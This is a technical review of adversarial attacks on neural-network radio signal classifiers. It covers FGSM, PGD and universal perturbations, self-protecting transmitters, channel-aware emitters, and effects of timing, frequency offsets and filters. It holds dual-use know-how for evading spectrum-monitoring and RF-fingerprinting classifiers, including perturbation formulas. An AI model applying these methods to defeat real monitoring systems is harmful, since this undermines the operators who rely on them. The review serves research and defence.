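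Taking the signs of the gradient's in-phase and quadrature components separately leaves only four possible values for each sample of the perturbation, all with the same magnitude and with phases a quarter turn apart. *A look at adversarial attacks on radio waveforms from discrete latent space* (2025) compares this typical form of FGSM with a variant that preserves the signal's phase. Large phase changes can make an attack easy to detect and the data impossible to decode. The study's hypothesis was that modulations that carry information in the phase would be less vulnerable to the phase-preserving variant, while amplitude modulations would be vulnerable to both.

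### Results with direct access

For their first experiment, Flowers and colleagues trained a network on RML2016.10a, using the VT-CNN2 design with longer filters. They attacked it with full knowledge of its weights and added no noise to the adversarial examples.

At R = 10 dB, the network did worse than random guessing, which would be right about 9% of the time with 11 modulations. Gaussian noise needed about six times as much power as FGSM (8 dB more) to reduce accuracy as much. Even at 30 dB, where the perturbation has a thousandth of the signal's power, FGSM reduced accuracy more than noise of equal power.

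An advantage of 8 dB is large for an attacker with limited power, but it is much less than the 24 dB expected from a purely linear model. That figure corresponds to FGSM's 16-fold advantage over random noise for a radio window. The network is probably far from linear over a step this large. Strong noise also hides the signal, so it causes errors whatever its direction.

Flowers and colleagues then tested whether a longer window makes a classifier more vulnerable. They generated a second dataset with five modulations and trained three copies of the network that differed only in input length: 128, 256 and 512 samples. Without an attack, accuracy increased with window length. Once R fell below 55 dB, the 256-sample network overtook the 512-sample one. Below 15 dB the original order was reversed, and the shortest window was the most accurate.

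This is expected if small changes add up over the input. The conversion formula doesn't contain the window's length, so at a given R every component changes by the same ε whatever the window's length, and a longer window has more components. However, the perturbation at 55 dB is extremely weak, so with only one network of each length, the change of order there could partly reflect chance differences in training. The complete reversal under strong attack is better evidence. Flowers and colleagues suggest that designers who expect attacks could choose a shorter window and accept lower accuracy on ordinary signals.

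They also tracked single signals as the attack grew stronger, recording the correct class's score minus the highest wrong-class score. This difference is negative when the attack succeeds. It became negative below about 15 dB for one BPSK signal and below about 30 dB for one QAM16 signal, so the QAM16 signal needed far less perturbation.

A stronger perturbation did not always make the attack more effective. At the highest strengths, the network labelled the QAM16 signal QAM64, but the correct class was only narrowly behind. FGSM computes its direction once, at the original input, so a large step can overshoot the region where the network is most wrong. The labels for the BPSK signal also stayed within the family of modulations that place symbols at fixed points in the I/Q plane. An attacker would probably find it harder to make the network label the signal as a frequency modulation.

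A BPSK signal lies entirely in the in-phase component, so the quadrature component showed only the FGSM perturbation, which looked like a box-shaped wave. In the in-phase component, the changes were most visible around the symbol positions. Flowers and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned something about symbol timing.

### Bit errors at the intended receiver

A self-protecting transmitter succeeds only if the friendly receiver can still decode the message. The usual measure of this is the bit error rate, the share of bits that the receiver decodes wrongly. Flowers and colleagues compared this rate with the eavesdropper's accuracy over ten thousand simulated trials at each SNR. They used an ordinary receiver that did not account for the perturbation.

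The perturbation a message can tolerate depends on the distance between the modulation's symbols. An error occurs when the perturbation and noise together move a symbol more than halfway to its neighbour. The table lists this half-distance next to the results, for an average symbol energy of 1.

| Modulation | Half the distance to the nearest neighbour | Effect of FGSM in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
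| BPSK | 1.00 | Eavesdropper's accuracy near 0% at R = 4 dB, for about 4 dB more transmission power |
| QPSK | 0.71 | Accuracy below 20%, for 4 dB more power |
| 8PSK | 0.38 | Bit errors even without noise at R = 8 dB or lower |
| QAM16 | 0.32 | Without noise, about 16% of bits wrong at R = 4 dB and 25% at 0 dB |

The extra power is the amount the transmitter needs to bring the bit error rate back to its level without an attack. Besides its widely spaced symbols, BPSK has the advantage that the receiver decodes it using only the in-phase component, so the half of the perturbation's power in the quadrature component does not harm the message.

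At an SNR above 15 dB, FGSM at R = 4 dB reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy on BPSK to about 0% with no noticeable effect on the bit error rate. Flowers and colleagues consider an SNR of 10 dB a more reasonable test. At that SNR, a weaker attack at R = 8 dB required about 2 dB more power, or 1.6 times the original, but the eavesdropper still identified 20% of the signals. Preventing the eavesdropper from identifying them required R = 4 dB and about 2.5 times the original power.

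For 8PSK, the transmitter would need error-correcting codes to lower the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20%, unless the eavesdropper had poor reception. For QAM16, strong attacks often harmed the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper. At the same bit error rate, sending an unmodified signal through more noise lowered the eavesdropper's accuracy more than the attack did. Weaker attacks worked best when the eavesdropper received a very clean signal, for instance from close by. Flowers and colleagues suggest reducing power or steering the beam away if the eavesdropper has poor reception.

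They concluded that the attack usually harms the eavesdropper more than the transmitter. Flowers's thesis, *Adversarial RFML*, calls this advantage limited "because the signal quickly becomes unintelligible". The first conclusion holds mainly for BPSK and, with more harm to the transmitter's own communication, for QPSK. The thesis's assessment fits 8PSK and QAM16 better.

### Noise at the eavesdropper

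Although noise makes ordinary signals harder to classify, it can help a network classify an adversarial example correctly. Flowers and colleagues added random noise to one BPSK signal with a perturbation at R = 10 dB, repeating this a thousand times at each SNR. At an SNR of 17 dB, the network gave the correct label in at least a quarter of the trials. When the noise was increased to about half the perturbation's power, the correct class had the highest average score.

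In a linear classifier with two classes, symmetric noise would restore the correct label in fewer than half of the trials, because its effect on the score would average zero and leave the average score on the wrong side. The result therefore suggests that the boundary curves around this example, with the correct class on several sides of it. FGSM moves the input into a region where the classifier is wrong, and noise in nearly any other direction can move it back out.

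A QPSK example, by contrast, became more sensitive at similar noise levels but kept its wrong label, and the 8PSK and QAM16 examples showed no such effect. Earlier researchers had proposed detecting adversarial examples by adding noise repeatedly and checking whether the label changes. On this evidence, the test would miss many adversarial examples and would work best when the noise and the perturbation have similar power.

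In the larger simulations, noise clearly weakened the attack on BPSK and, to a lesser extent, on 8PSK. Flowers and colleagues count three of the four modulations as affected. The third appears to be QAM16, where the evidence is less clear because accuracy on unmodified signals also rose slightly at an SNR of around 10 dB.

### Time offsets

The transmitter splits its signal into windows of 128 samples, computes a perturbation for each and joins the results. An eavesdropper does not know where these windows begin, so its own windows may not line up with them. A detector that waits for enough energy before reporting a signal may start late, and some systems deliberately classify overlapping windows. Flowers and colleagues call such a mismatch a near certainty.

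If the eavesdropper's window starts four samples late, it contains the last 124 samples of one perturbation and the first four of the next. Each value is still paired with the signal sample for which the transmitter computed it, but it reaches the network at a different input position. For example, the value meant for the fifth position arrives at the first, where the gradient may have the opposite sign.

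At R = 12 dB, a shift of four samples (half a symbol) raised the eavesdropper's accuracy by as much as 20%. Shifts of more than eight samples (a full symbol) did not weaken the attack significantly further. The network's accuracy on unmodified signals barely changed with the shift.

The attack weakens when the signal is shifted in time because the errors that FGSM found depended on timing, even though training had made the network's correct answers largely independent of it. If the network treated every shifted signal exactly alike, it would remain fooled, because the signal and its perturbation shift together. The problem would be worse in a cover attack, where the perturbation could also shift relative to the signal.

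### Frequency offsets

To examine a signal, the eavesdropper must first shift it down from its carrier frequency. A small error in the estimated carrier leaves a frequency offset, which makes the samples rotate steadily in the I/Q plane. An offset of 0.1% of the sample rate turns each sample 0.36 degrees more than the previous one. By the end of a 128-sample window, the rotation reaches about 46 degrees.

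Rotation mixes the two components whose signs FGSM chose separately. A perturbation of (ε, ε) becomes about (0, 1.41ε) after a 45-degree turn and (−ε, ε) after a quarter turn. Its power is unchanged, but the change to the in-phase component disappears at 45 degrees and is reversed at 90. The signal rotates by the same angle, so, as with a time offset, the attack would still work if the network's response did not depend on the rotation.

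Flowers and colleagues tested this on a 128-sample network they had trained with offsets of up to 1% in either direction. The network classified unmodified signals well throughout that range, but the adversarial examples were much more sensitive to offsets. Even the smallest offset tested, 0.1%, raised the network's accuracy on them by about 10% at SNRs of both 10 and 20 dB.

Flowers and colleagues suggest that an eavesdropper could exploit this fragility by classifying several copies of a signal with different time and frequency offsets. This could reveal an adversarial example and perhaps recover the correct label. Each copy requires another run of the network, so a small receiver could monitor less of the spectrum in real time.

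### Filters

Receivers usually first filter out frequencies outside the signal's band. Flowers and colleagues warned that this could remove part of a perturbation, but they did not simulate it. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025) simulated it in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, using a ResNet18 classifier and a synthetic dataset of 26 modulations. They set the perturbation to a hundredth of the signal's power (R = 20 dB) and the SNR to 18 dB.

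Without a filter, FGSM changed the label of 91.88% of the signals the classifier had labeled correctly. With a filter 135 kHz wide, the rate fell to 41.08%. The rate for the iterated attack PGD fell by slightly more, from 97.65% to 44.62%, so taking more steps did not prevent the drop.

The perturbation loses power in the filter because its values can jump from one extreme to the other between neighbouring samples, and such jumps contain high frequencies. Wen and colleagues found FGSM's energy spread evenly across the band. At their sampling rate of 200 kHz, the filter passes 67.5% of the band, so a perturbation with such an even spread should lose about a third of its power, or 1.7 dB. They measured a loss of 1.59 dB relative to the signal.

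The filter reduced the attack's effect much more than its power. The classifier may have been most sensitive to the removed frequencies, or the filter may have disrupted the pattern of the remaining perturbation. An unfiltered attack at the same reduced power would help distinguish these explanations, but Wen and colleagues do not report one.

Their own attack applies the filter to the gradient at each of ten steps, before taking the sign. It then restricts the perturbation to the parts of the signal that most influence the classifier. Its success rate fell only from 92.84% to 90.17% after filtering, and stayed near or above 88% with three other types of filter and two wider bandwidths. The attack requires a rough guess of the eavesdropper's filter, which is plausible because the signal's own bandwidth limits the choice. The experiments did not measure bit errors, so they don't show how well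 the message survives.

### Perturbations that spare the message

McClintick modified FGSM to protect the friendly receiver. The first change keeps the perturbation only at the symbol positions, and only where its sign matches the signal's. The remaining perturbation pushes each component further from zero. A QPSK receiver decides each bit from the sign of a component, so this push cannot cause an error on its own. In QAM16, it could move an inner symbol towards an outer one, so the method does not suit modulations that carry data in the amplitude.

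The second change passes the perturbation through the same pulse-shaping filter as the signal, so both occupy the same band. McClintick simulated both changes for QPSK at an SNR of 0 dB. Ordinary FGSM caused more bit errors as its power grew, while the sign-matched version never increased them. The sign-matched version was less effective against the classifier because it concentrated the power in fewer samples. FGSM with the filter alone was the most effective attack on the classifier.

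McClintick says that combining both changes does not harm communication when the transmitter has enough power. This is true when the bit error rate is compared with that of the original signal sent alone. However, using the same extra power to amplify the whole signal evenly would have reduced bit errors further.

To avoid computing a new gradient for every block of signal, DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, replaced FGSM with a second neural network that takes in a signal and produces the altered version in one forward pass. They trained this network to minimise a weighted sum of three losses:

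- an adversarial loss, which grows with the eavesdropper's confidence in the correct modulation
- a communication loss, the bit error rate multiplied by how far the symbols have moved
- a power loss, the perturbation's energy divided by the signal's

The bit error rate alone would not work as a training loss because a receiver's decision about a bit jumps between 0 and 1, which provides no useful gradient. The distance that a symbol moves does provide one. During training, DelVecchio and colleagues also randomly shifted the eavesdropper's window by up to eight samples. They report that error-correcting codes improved the attack even when the network had no explicit information about the code.

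This approach moves the gradient computation into training but still produces a different perturbation for each signal. Training the network also requires the eavesdropper's classifier or a good substitute.

### Simulated channels and real radios

Flowers and colleagues simulated their "over the air" attacks in the software toolkit GNU Radio. The simulation included noise, time offsets and frequency offsets, but no fading or echoes, and it assumed that the friendly receiver was perfectly synchronised. They discussed distortion in power amplifiers and the limited precision of analog-to-digital converters but modelled neither. The attacker always knew the network's weights and accepted any wrong label, so the results don't cover targeted attacks or attacks on an unknown classifier.

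McClintick tested FGSM on hardware by connecting two software-defined radios with a coaxial cable. Software on the transmitting side computed the gradient for each stretch of signal and added the perturbation just before transmission. The classifier was a deeper network that sorted windows of 4,096 samples into 22 modulations. FGSM perturbations of varying strength reduced its precision, the share of its labels that were correct, from 96.35% to 59.23%. Frequency-shift keying, which carries data in jumps between frequencies, was the hardest modulation to disguise.

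McClintick also used a single gradient-sign step towards the least likely class to compare the cable with a simulated channel. This step lowered precision by 28.8 percentage points in simulation and 27.7 points over the cable, so the hardware weakened the attack only slightly. The attack needed as much power as the signal to bring the classifier close to guessing, whereas FGSM did this to the smaller network of Flowers and colleagues with a tenth of the signal's power. The networks, datasets and attacks all differ, so the cause of the gap is unclear.

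A cable also removes most of what makes a radio channel difficult, including echoes and changes in signal strength. The transmitter in this experiment was perturbing its own signal, which it had in full before sending. In a cover attack, a separate device would have to perturb someone else's signal. Flowers and colleagues left that attack to future work.

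## Can an attacker on the air know the signal it must perturb?

A transmitter knows its own signal before sending it, but a separate emitter usually cannot know that signal in time to perturb it. FGSM needs the complete window of samples, and by the time the emitter has received it, the window has already reached the classifier. Even an attacker who knows the transmitted signal does not know exactly what the classifier receives, because the channel alters both the signal and the perturbation.

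### Why the perturbation arrives too late

A window of 128 samples at one million samples per second lasts 128 microseconds. To attack it with FGSM, a separate emitter has to:

1. receive all 128 samples,
2. run the classifier forwards and backwards to compute the gradient,
3. transmit the perturbation so that each value reaches the receiver together with its matching sample.

The first value of the perturbation should arrive with the first sample of the signal, but the emitter doesn't have the last sample until 127 microseconds later. Faster hardware shortens the computation but not this wait. Moving the emitter doesn't help much either, because the path from the transmitter through the emitter to the receiver is never shorter than the straight line between transmitter and receiver. Radio waves travel about 300 metres per microsecond, so the original signal would have to take a detour of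 38 kilometres to give the emitter the 127 microseconds it needs.

A longer window gives the emitter more time to compute but also makes it wait longer for the last sample. Wen and colleagues used windows of 1,024 samples, which last about 5 milliseconds at their sampling rate.

Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, call PGD impractical for radio because each input needs several rounds of backpropagation and modern radios handle around 10 million samples per second. A transmitter perturbing its own signal could solve this throughput problem with more processors, and could delay the signal until the computation is finished, but a separate emitter cannot delay someone else's signal.

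The emitter can rarely predict the rest of the window. At eight samples per symbol, a window holds 16 symbols. If the modulation is QPSK and half the window has arrived, the remaining eight symbols carry 16 unknown bits, which allows 65,536 continuations. The emitter could look for a perturbation that works on most of them, but that perturbation would be partly universal rather than specific to the input. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels*, Kim, Sagduyu and colleagues (2020) also call it impractical to assume that the attacker always knows the classifier's input, "due to synchronization issues".

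### Signals with a public beginning

Some transmissions begin with a publicly known sequence. A packet in LoRa, a low-power radio system for small devices, starts with eight identical preamble symbols, which receivers use for synchronisation. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied classifiers that recognise individual devices by the small distortions their hardware causes in this preamble.

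In their model of a live attack, the emitter synchronises on the first two preamble symbols and starts transmitting up to a millisecond later. Each symbol lasts about 1.02 milliseconds at their settings, so the perturbation can cover between 5.1 and 6.1 of the preamble's 8.2 milliseconds. This emitter did better than one that transmitted continuously without synchronising, but worse than an ideal attacker whose perturbation covered the whole preamble.

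The emitter can use the public preamble to determine when to transmit and roughly what the signal looks like, but not the hardware distortions that the classifier uses to identify the device. Ma and colleagues therefore used a universal perturbation for these tests and called FGSM and PGD impractical, since both need a new perturbation for every packet.

With direct access, FGSM had misled their convolutional network on 87.2% of packets at a perturbation-to-signal ratio of only −54 dB. But they added that perturbation to a processed spectrogram, a picture of the signal's frequencies over time, and did not look for a radio transmission that would produce the same change at the receiver.

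### A transmitter that perturbs its own signal

Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, avoided the timing problem by giving the attack to the transmitter. It wants to hide its modulation from an intruder while an ordinary receiver, unaware of the perturbation, still decodes the message. In their basic method, the transmitter:

1. encodes the message with an error-correcting code, modulates it and divides it into blocks of 128 I/Q samples, each block with an energy of 128,
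2. runs 20 steps of PGD against the intruder's classifier, with the perturbation's Euclidean length limited to 3,
3. scales the result back to the permitted power and transmits it.

A perturbation of length 3 has an energy of 9, about 7% of the block's energy, or 11.5 dB below the signal. As published, the formula for each step changes all 256 components by 0.2, which gives a length of 3.2. The first step is therefore an FGSM step shrunk slightly to a length of 3, and the other 19 adjust its direction. The scaling in the last step takes some of the perturbation's power from the message.

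Hameed and colleagues simulated eight modulations over a channel that only adds noise. The intruder had a separate neural network for each noise level. These are its accuracies at an SNR of 20 dB, where the perturbation is about seven times as strong as the noise:

| Modulation | Original signal | Perturbed signal |
|---|---|---|
| 8PSK | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| GFSK | 100% | 2% |
| QPSK | 99.6% | 7% |
| PAM4 | 100% | 9.6% |
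| QAM16 | 48% | 37.6% |
| QAM64 | 52.6% | 37.6% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96.3% |

The average falls from 87% to 33%, but the results vary widely between modulations. GFSK and CPFSK both carry data in the frequency, yet the attack almost always disguised one and hardly ever the other. BPSK was also hard to disguise, although Flowers and colleagues had found it the most suitable modulation for a transmitter protecting itself. Their strongest results for BPSK required a perturbation only 4 dB below the signal, more than five times as much power as here, and they used a different classifier.

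Decoding errors also varied by modulation. With the intruder's network trained for an SNR of 10 dB, the receiver decoded BPSK, QPSK, GFSK and CPFSK without errors at every perturbation length from 1 to 6. Errors increased sharply for QAM64, whose symbols lie close together.

Hameed and colleagues reduced these errors by including the bit error rate in the attack. One version subtracts a multiple of the error rate from the loss that the transmitter maximises. The other removes the part of each step that would change the error rate. Because the error rate has no usable gradient, they estimated one by making small random changes to the signal and counting the resulting errors. At SNRs of 12 dB or more, both versions hid the modulation about as well as the basic method and caused fewer bit errors, although QAM64 still had many more errors than without a perturbation. With one version, a stronger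 error-correcting code, which sends two bits for every message bit instead of three for every two, removed the remaining QAM64 errors at SNRs of 16 dB or more.

The transmitter processed 100 blocks together to save computation. At one million samples per second, it would have to buffer 12.8 milliseconds of signal, which is possible if its users tolerate the delay.

The attack's success also depended on how the intruder had trained its classifier. Hameed and colleagues trained a single network on all noise levels, starting with the cleanest signals and gradually adding noisier ones. It still identified more than 60% of signals, even under their strongest attack of the usual length. Longer perturbations lowered its accuracy but caused more bit errors.

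*Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) studies a transmitter that knows the eavesdropper's classifier and how it splits a signal into frequencies. The transmitter computes the perturbation on those frequency features, then converts the result back into a waveform to transmit. Stronger perturbations reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy to a low level.

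### Knowing what was sent

The transmitter computes its gradient at the signal it sends, but the classifier receives that signal with noise. To measure the effect of this difference, Hameed and colleagues compared their method with an "oracle" that computes the perturbation from the noisy samples the intruder receives and adds it directly to those samples. No transmitter could do this, because the noise arises only after transmission.

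At SNRs below about −5 dB, only the oracle noticeably reduced the intruder's accuracy. The realistic attack began to work above that level and approached the oracle as the noise decreased. From 0 dB upwards, the intruder's accuracy under the realistic attack fell as its reception improved, because there was less noise to mask the perturbation.

A perturbation made for the transmitted signal can tolerate a lot of noise. Sandler and colleagues simulated noise added after the perturbation and found that PGD remained effective when the noise was as strong as the perturbation. Universal perturbations lost their advantage over ordinary noise as the added noise increased.

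### The second channel

For a separate emitter, the signal and the perturbation also take different paths. Kim and colleagues analysed this case in *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020). For each sample, the classifier receives

r = h₁·x + h₂·δ + n,

where x is the transmitted signal, δ the perturbation, n the receiver's noise, h₁ the channel from the transmitter and h₂ the channel from the emitter. All of these are complex numbers, which combine the in-phase and quadrature components into one quantity. The size of h₂ weakens or strengthens the perturbation, and its angle rotates it. If h₂ is 0.5i, for example, the perturbation arrives at half its original amplitude and turned by 90 degrees, so a change intended for the in-phase component ends up in the quadrature component.

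Let g be the gradient of the loss at the classifier's input, also written as a complex number for each sample. To first order, the perturbation raises the loss by the sum over all samples of

Re(g*·h₂·δ),

where the star reverses a number's angle and Re takes the real part. For a given transmitted power, this sum is largest when

δ = c·h₂*·g,

with the constant c setting the power. Multiplying by h₂* rotates the perturbation in advance by the opposite of the channel's rotation. It also puts more power into the samples that the channel carries well. The perturbation arrives as c·|h₂|²·g, with the right phase in every sample. For the sign version, under a limit on each transmitted component, the emitter takes the signs of the two components of h₂*·g instead of those of g.

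Kim and colleagues call this the maximum received perturbation power attack. They compare it with channel inversion, which divides the desired perturbation by h₂ so that it arrives with exactly the right shape. Inversion spends most of its power on the samples that the channel carries worst. A two-sample example shows the difference. Suppose the gradient is (1, 1), the channel is (i, 0.5), and the transmitted perturbation has a length of 1:

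| Emitter's choice | Transmitted | Received | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the channel | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71i, 0.35) | 0.35 |
| Invert the channel | (−0.45i, 0.89) | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.89 |
| Maximise received power | (−0.89i, 0.45) | (0.89, 0.22) | 1.12 |

They also tried a compromise that minimises the squared distance between the received perturbation and the desired one within the power limit.

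### Results with and without channel knowledge

Kim and colleagues simulated these attacks on VT-CNN2 with RML2016.10a, mostly at an SNR of 10 dB. The emitter was ten times the reference distance from the receiver. In their formula, this distance alone reduces the perturbation's amplitude to 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, a power loss of 54 dB. Obstacles and random fading change it further.

Kim and colleagues used Sadeghi and Larsson's attack as the baseline, since it assumes that the perturbation reaches the classifier unchanged. Over the simulated channel, this attack barely lowered accuracy when the perturbation was weak compared with the noise. Channel-aware attacks reduced accuracy significantly. Among targeted attacks, which aim for a chosen wrong class, maximising the received power was more effective than inverting the channel. At most perturbation strengths, the untargeted version of the power-maximising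 attack was the most effective of all the attacks. Kim and colleagues explain that a targeted attack can choose from only ten directions, one for each wrong class, while an untargeted attack has no such restriction.

The advantage over inversion depends on the simulation's formulas, which let the channel h₂ differ from one sample to the next. If h₂ stayed the same throughout the window, inverting it and multiplying by its conjugate would give the same perturbation after adjusting for power. Real channels often change little in 128 microseconds. At a carrier frequency of 1 GHz, the phase would turn by less than 5 degrees in that time if the receiver were driving directly towards the emitter at 30 metres per second. The channel model also multiplies each sample separately, so it leaves out echoes that spill from one sample into the next.

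The phase is hard to know even when the channel is steady. At 5 GHz, the frequency Sandler and colleagues used, the wavelength is 6 centimetres, so lengthening the path by 3 centimetres reverses the perturbation's sign. The radios' oscillators must also run at the same frequency. If they differ by one part in a million, the perturbation drifts about half a turn from its intended phase over 1,024 samples at 10 million samples per second.

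An emitter that knows the exact signal but only the channel's distribution can draw many random channels, compute a perturbation for each and use the leading direction they share. Kim and colleagues found this less effective than an attack that knew the exact channel but not the particular input, and used 40 signals collected earlier instead. In their simulations, knowing the channel therefore helped the attacker more than knowing the exact signal. This is plausible when the channel's phase is completely unknown, because a fixed perturbation then lowers the loss as often as it raises it, to first order.

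Adding more emitters does not necessarily help the attacker. *Adversarial Attacks with Multiple Antennas Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classifiers* (2020), which uses the same channel model, reports that the classifier's accuracy did not drop when more adversaries took part.

### Why another receiver escapes

An attack fitted to one channel can fail completely at another receiver. In the two-sample example, suppose a second receiver has the same gradient but the channel (−i, 0.5). The best perturbation for the original receiver arrives at the second as (−0.89, 0.22) and lowers the loss by 0.67, so it helps the second receiver's classifier.

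Kim and colleagues simulated two receivers and found that a perturbation designed for one had no effect on the other. They attribute this to the different channels. Their two classifiers had the same architecture but different training data, so differences between the networks may also have contributed.

To fool both receivers with one transmission, the emitter can add their gradients after multiplying each by the conjugate of its own channel:

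δ = c·(w₁·h₂₁*·g₁ + w₂·h₂₂*·g₂),

where h₂₁ and h₂₂ are the channels to the two receivers, g₁ and g₂ are their gradients, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set their priority. This joint design was more effective at every strength tested than designing two perturbations separately and adding them. Equal weights worked best when the two channels had the same distribution. When the second channel's fading had twice the variance, weights of two thirds and one third worked best, giving priority to the receiver with the weaker channel. The emitter now needs the exact input, channel and classifier of both receivers.

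### Which assumptions remain

| What the emitter needs | White-box attacks | Later versions by Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier | Known exactly | A substitute network |
| The classifier's input | Known exactly | Signals collected earlier |
| The channel to the receiver | Known exactly | Only its distribution |
| Alignment in time | Assumed | Still assumed |

An attacker who computes the perturbation from earlier signals instead of the exact input doesn't have to wait for the window, but must still align the perturbation with the transmitter's signal. Kim and colleagues' system model assumes this alignment, so their simulations do not show what happens when the perturbation arrives a few samples early or late.

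### Tests with real radios

In McClintick's cable experiment, the transmitter perturbed its own signal. More recent laboratory work also relies on help an outside attacker would lack. *SATversary* (2025), a study of classifiers that identify satellite transmitters, sent signals between two software-defined radios through a cable or a channel emulator. The radios shared a clock, each message began with a sharp rise in power to align the samples, and a header with a known phase was used to correct the phase rotation.

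*Zero-Knowledge Remote Adversarial Attack against Wi-Fi-based Human Activity Recognition for Privacy Protection* (2026) describes a live over-the-air test of an attack on a system that infers people's activities from how they disturb Wi-Fi signals. The attacker estimates the channel from a received training field, a sequence that Wi-Fi devices send so that receivers can measure the channel. A neural network trained in advance then computes a perturbation, which the attacker transmits as part of a modified training field. The live results followed a similar trend to the offline results, and the live attack succeeded more often at low perturbation power. The attack also disturbed the receiver's channel estimates, which concentrated bit errors in particular packets.

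Two features make this task easier than attacking a modulation classifier with FGSM. The training field is a known sequence, so the system does not have to guess its data. The system also updates the perturbation only 50 times per second, which leaves 20 milliseconds between updates, over 150 times the length of the 128-microsecond window. Each perturbation takes about 220,000 arithmetic operations, a small load for a modern processor.

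Sandler and colleagues transmitted perturbations from a separate radio without synchronising it to the signal, but they had prepared those perturbations in advance to work on many inputs. They found no substitute that was fast enough for targeted attacks made for individual samples. None of these experiments demonstrates a separate emitter computing a perturbation for someone else's unknown signal and delivering it to the samples it was computed for.

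## What do attacks use when the signal is unknown?

An attacker who cannot know the signal uses a universal perturbation, computed beforehand from other signals. For radio classifiers, the attacker can compute the gradient at some sample signals and use the direction these gradients share. The resulting perturbation needs more power to fool the classifier as often as one made for the actual signal. If the attacker keeps reusing it, the receiver can estimate it and subtract it.

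### The direction that gradients share

Sadeghi and Larsson published this method as their Algorithm 2:

1. Choose N sample signals at random, with their correct labels.
2. At each sample, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and scale it to length 1.
3. Stack the gradients as the rows of a matrix. For windows of 128 I/Q samples, it has 256 columns.
4. Use singular value decomposition to find the matrix's first principal component, a direction of length 1.
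5. Multiply this direction by the largest length that the power limit allows.

The second step is the fast gradient method (FGM) without its final scaling, so the algorithm condenses N input-specific attacks into one vector. The first principal component is the vector v of length 1 that maximises

(n₁·v)² + (n₂·v)² + … + (n_N·v)²,

where nᵢ is the scaled gradient at sample i. A term is 1 if v lies along that sample's gradient and 0 if the two are perpendicular. A direction that suits only one sample adds little to the sum, so a direction that many gradients partly follow usually wins.

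Suppose four windows with three components each have the gradients (0.6, 0.8, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.8), (0.6, −0.8, 0) and (0.6, 0, −0.8). Each gradient has its largest entry in the second or third component, but the gradients disagree about the signs there. The sum of squares is 1.44 for the first component and 1.28 for each of the others, so the first principal component is (1, 0, 0). The table gives the predicted rise in loss for perturbations of length 1:

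| Perturbation | Window 1 | Window 2 | Window 3 | Window 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGM for window 1 | 1 | 0.36 | −0.28 | 0.36 |
| Shared direction | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The shared direction works on all four windows, but less well than each window's own FGM step. To match those steps, a perturbation along the shared direction would have to be 1.67 times as long, which takes 2.8 times the power (4.4 dB more).

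Scaling the gradients to equal length gives every sample the same influence. A classifier's loss has a very small gradient at samples it classifies correctly with high confidence, so without scaling, the result would depend mostly on samples it misclassifies or classifies with low confidence.

Sadeghi and Larsson say they chose the first principal component because it accounts for as much of the variability among the gradients as possible. This is true only if one measures variability from zero. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the mean first, which in the example would remove the 0.6 that all four gradients share and leave only the components in which they differ. The published formula skips this step, so it keeps the shared part.

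As in Kamath and colleagues' theorem, the squares also hide the sign. *On the Fragility of AI-Based Channel Decoders under Small Channel Perturbations* includes a derivation that shows where this matters. If the curvature of the loss is at most β, a step of size α along v raises the loss at sample i by at least

α·(qᵢ·v) − βα²/2,

where qᵢ is the unscaled gradient. The best α for that sample is (qᵢ·v)/β, which guarantees a rise of (qᵢ·v)²/(2β). Averaged over the samples, this guarantee is largest when v is the first principal component of the gradients. But the best α differs from sample to sample and is negative for some, while an emitter that does not know the signal has to use one value for all. It can at least try both signs on the sample signals and keep the better one.

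### Accuracy and speed

Sadeghi and Larsson compared Algorithm 2 on VT-CNN2 with Gaussian noise, as in ordinary jamming, and with the 2016 algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, all at equal power. At a perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR) of −10 dB, Algorithm 2 reduced the network's accuracy by about half. It caused more errors than the 2016 algorithm and far more than noise.

On photographs, the older algorithm had done much better when it could use thousands of samples, so the ranking may depend on how many signals the attacker has collected. For their timing test, Sadeghi and Larsson used 50 signals with an SNR of 10 dB and a single graphics card:

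| PSR | 2016 algorithm | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 dB | 20.5 s | 0.3 s |
| −14 dB | 25.1 s | 0.3 s |
| −20 dB | 30.5 s | 0.3 s |

The older algorithm takes longer at low power, presumably because a weaker vector fails on more samples and each failure requires another input-specific perturbation. Algorithm 2 needs one gradient per sample and one decomposition of a small matrix. It applies the power limit only in the final multiplication, so the attacker can reuse the same direction at any power.

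Even in 0.3 seconds, about 2,300 windows pass at one million samples per second, but the attacker does this work before the attack. The extra speed helps mainly when the perturbation needs frequent updating, for example because the receiver's owner retrains the classifier.

### Random time shifts and a substitute network

An emitter that does not know where the receiver's windows begin can transmit its 128-sample perturbation over and over. Any 128 consecutive samples then contain the whole perturbation, but they may start in the middle and wrap round, which is called a circular shift. For example, if the perturbation were four samples long (a, b, c, d), a window might contain (c, d, a, b).

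Sadeghi and Larsson found that randomly shifted versions of their perturbation were nearly as damaging as the aligned one. FGSM perturbations were more sensitive to shifts in the simulations by Flowers and colleagues.

Sadeghi and Larsson showed this tolerance of shifts only by experiment, but an idealised argument makes it plausible. Suppose a circular shift of the signal never changes the classifier's output, and signals are equally likely to start at any point in the window. The gradients then have no preferred position, and the first principal component is a pure tone at the frequency where the gradients are strongest. Shifting a tone changes only its phase, so the sum of squares stays the same. But a shift of half a period reverses the tone's sign, and an unchanged sum of squares does not guarantee that the reversed tone also fools the classifier. VT-CNN2 meets the two assumed conditions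 only approximately.

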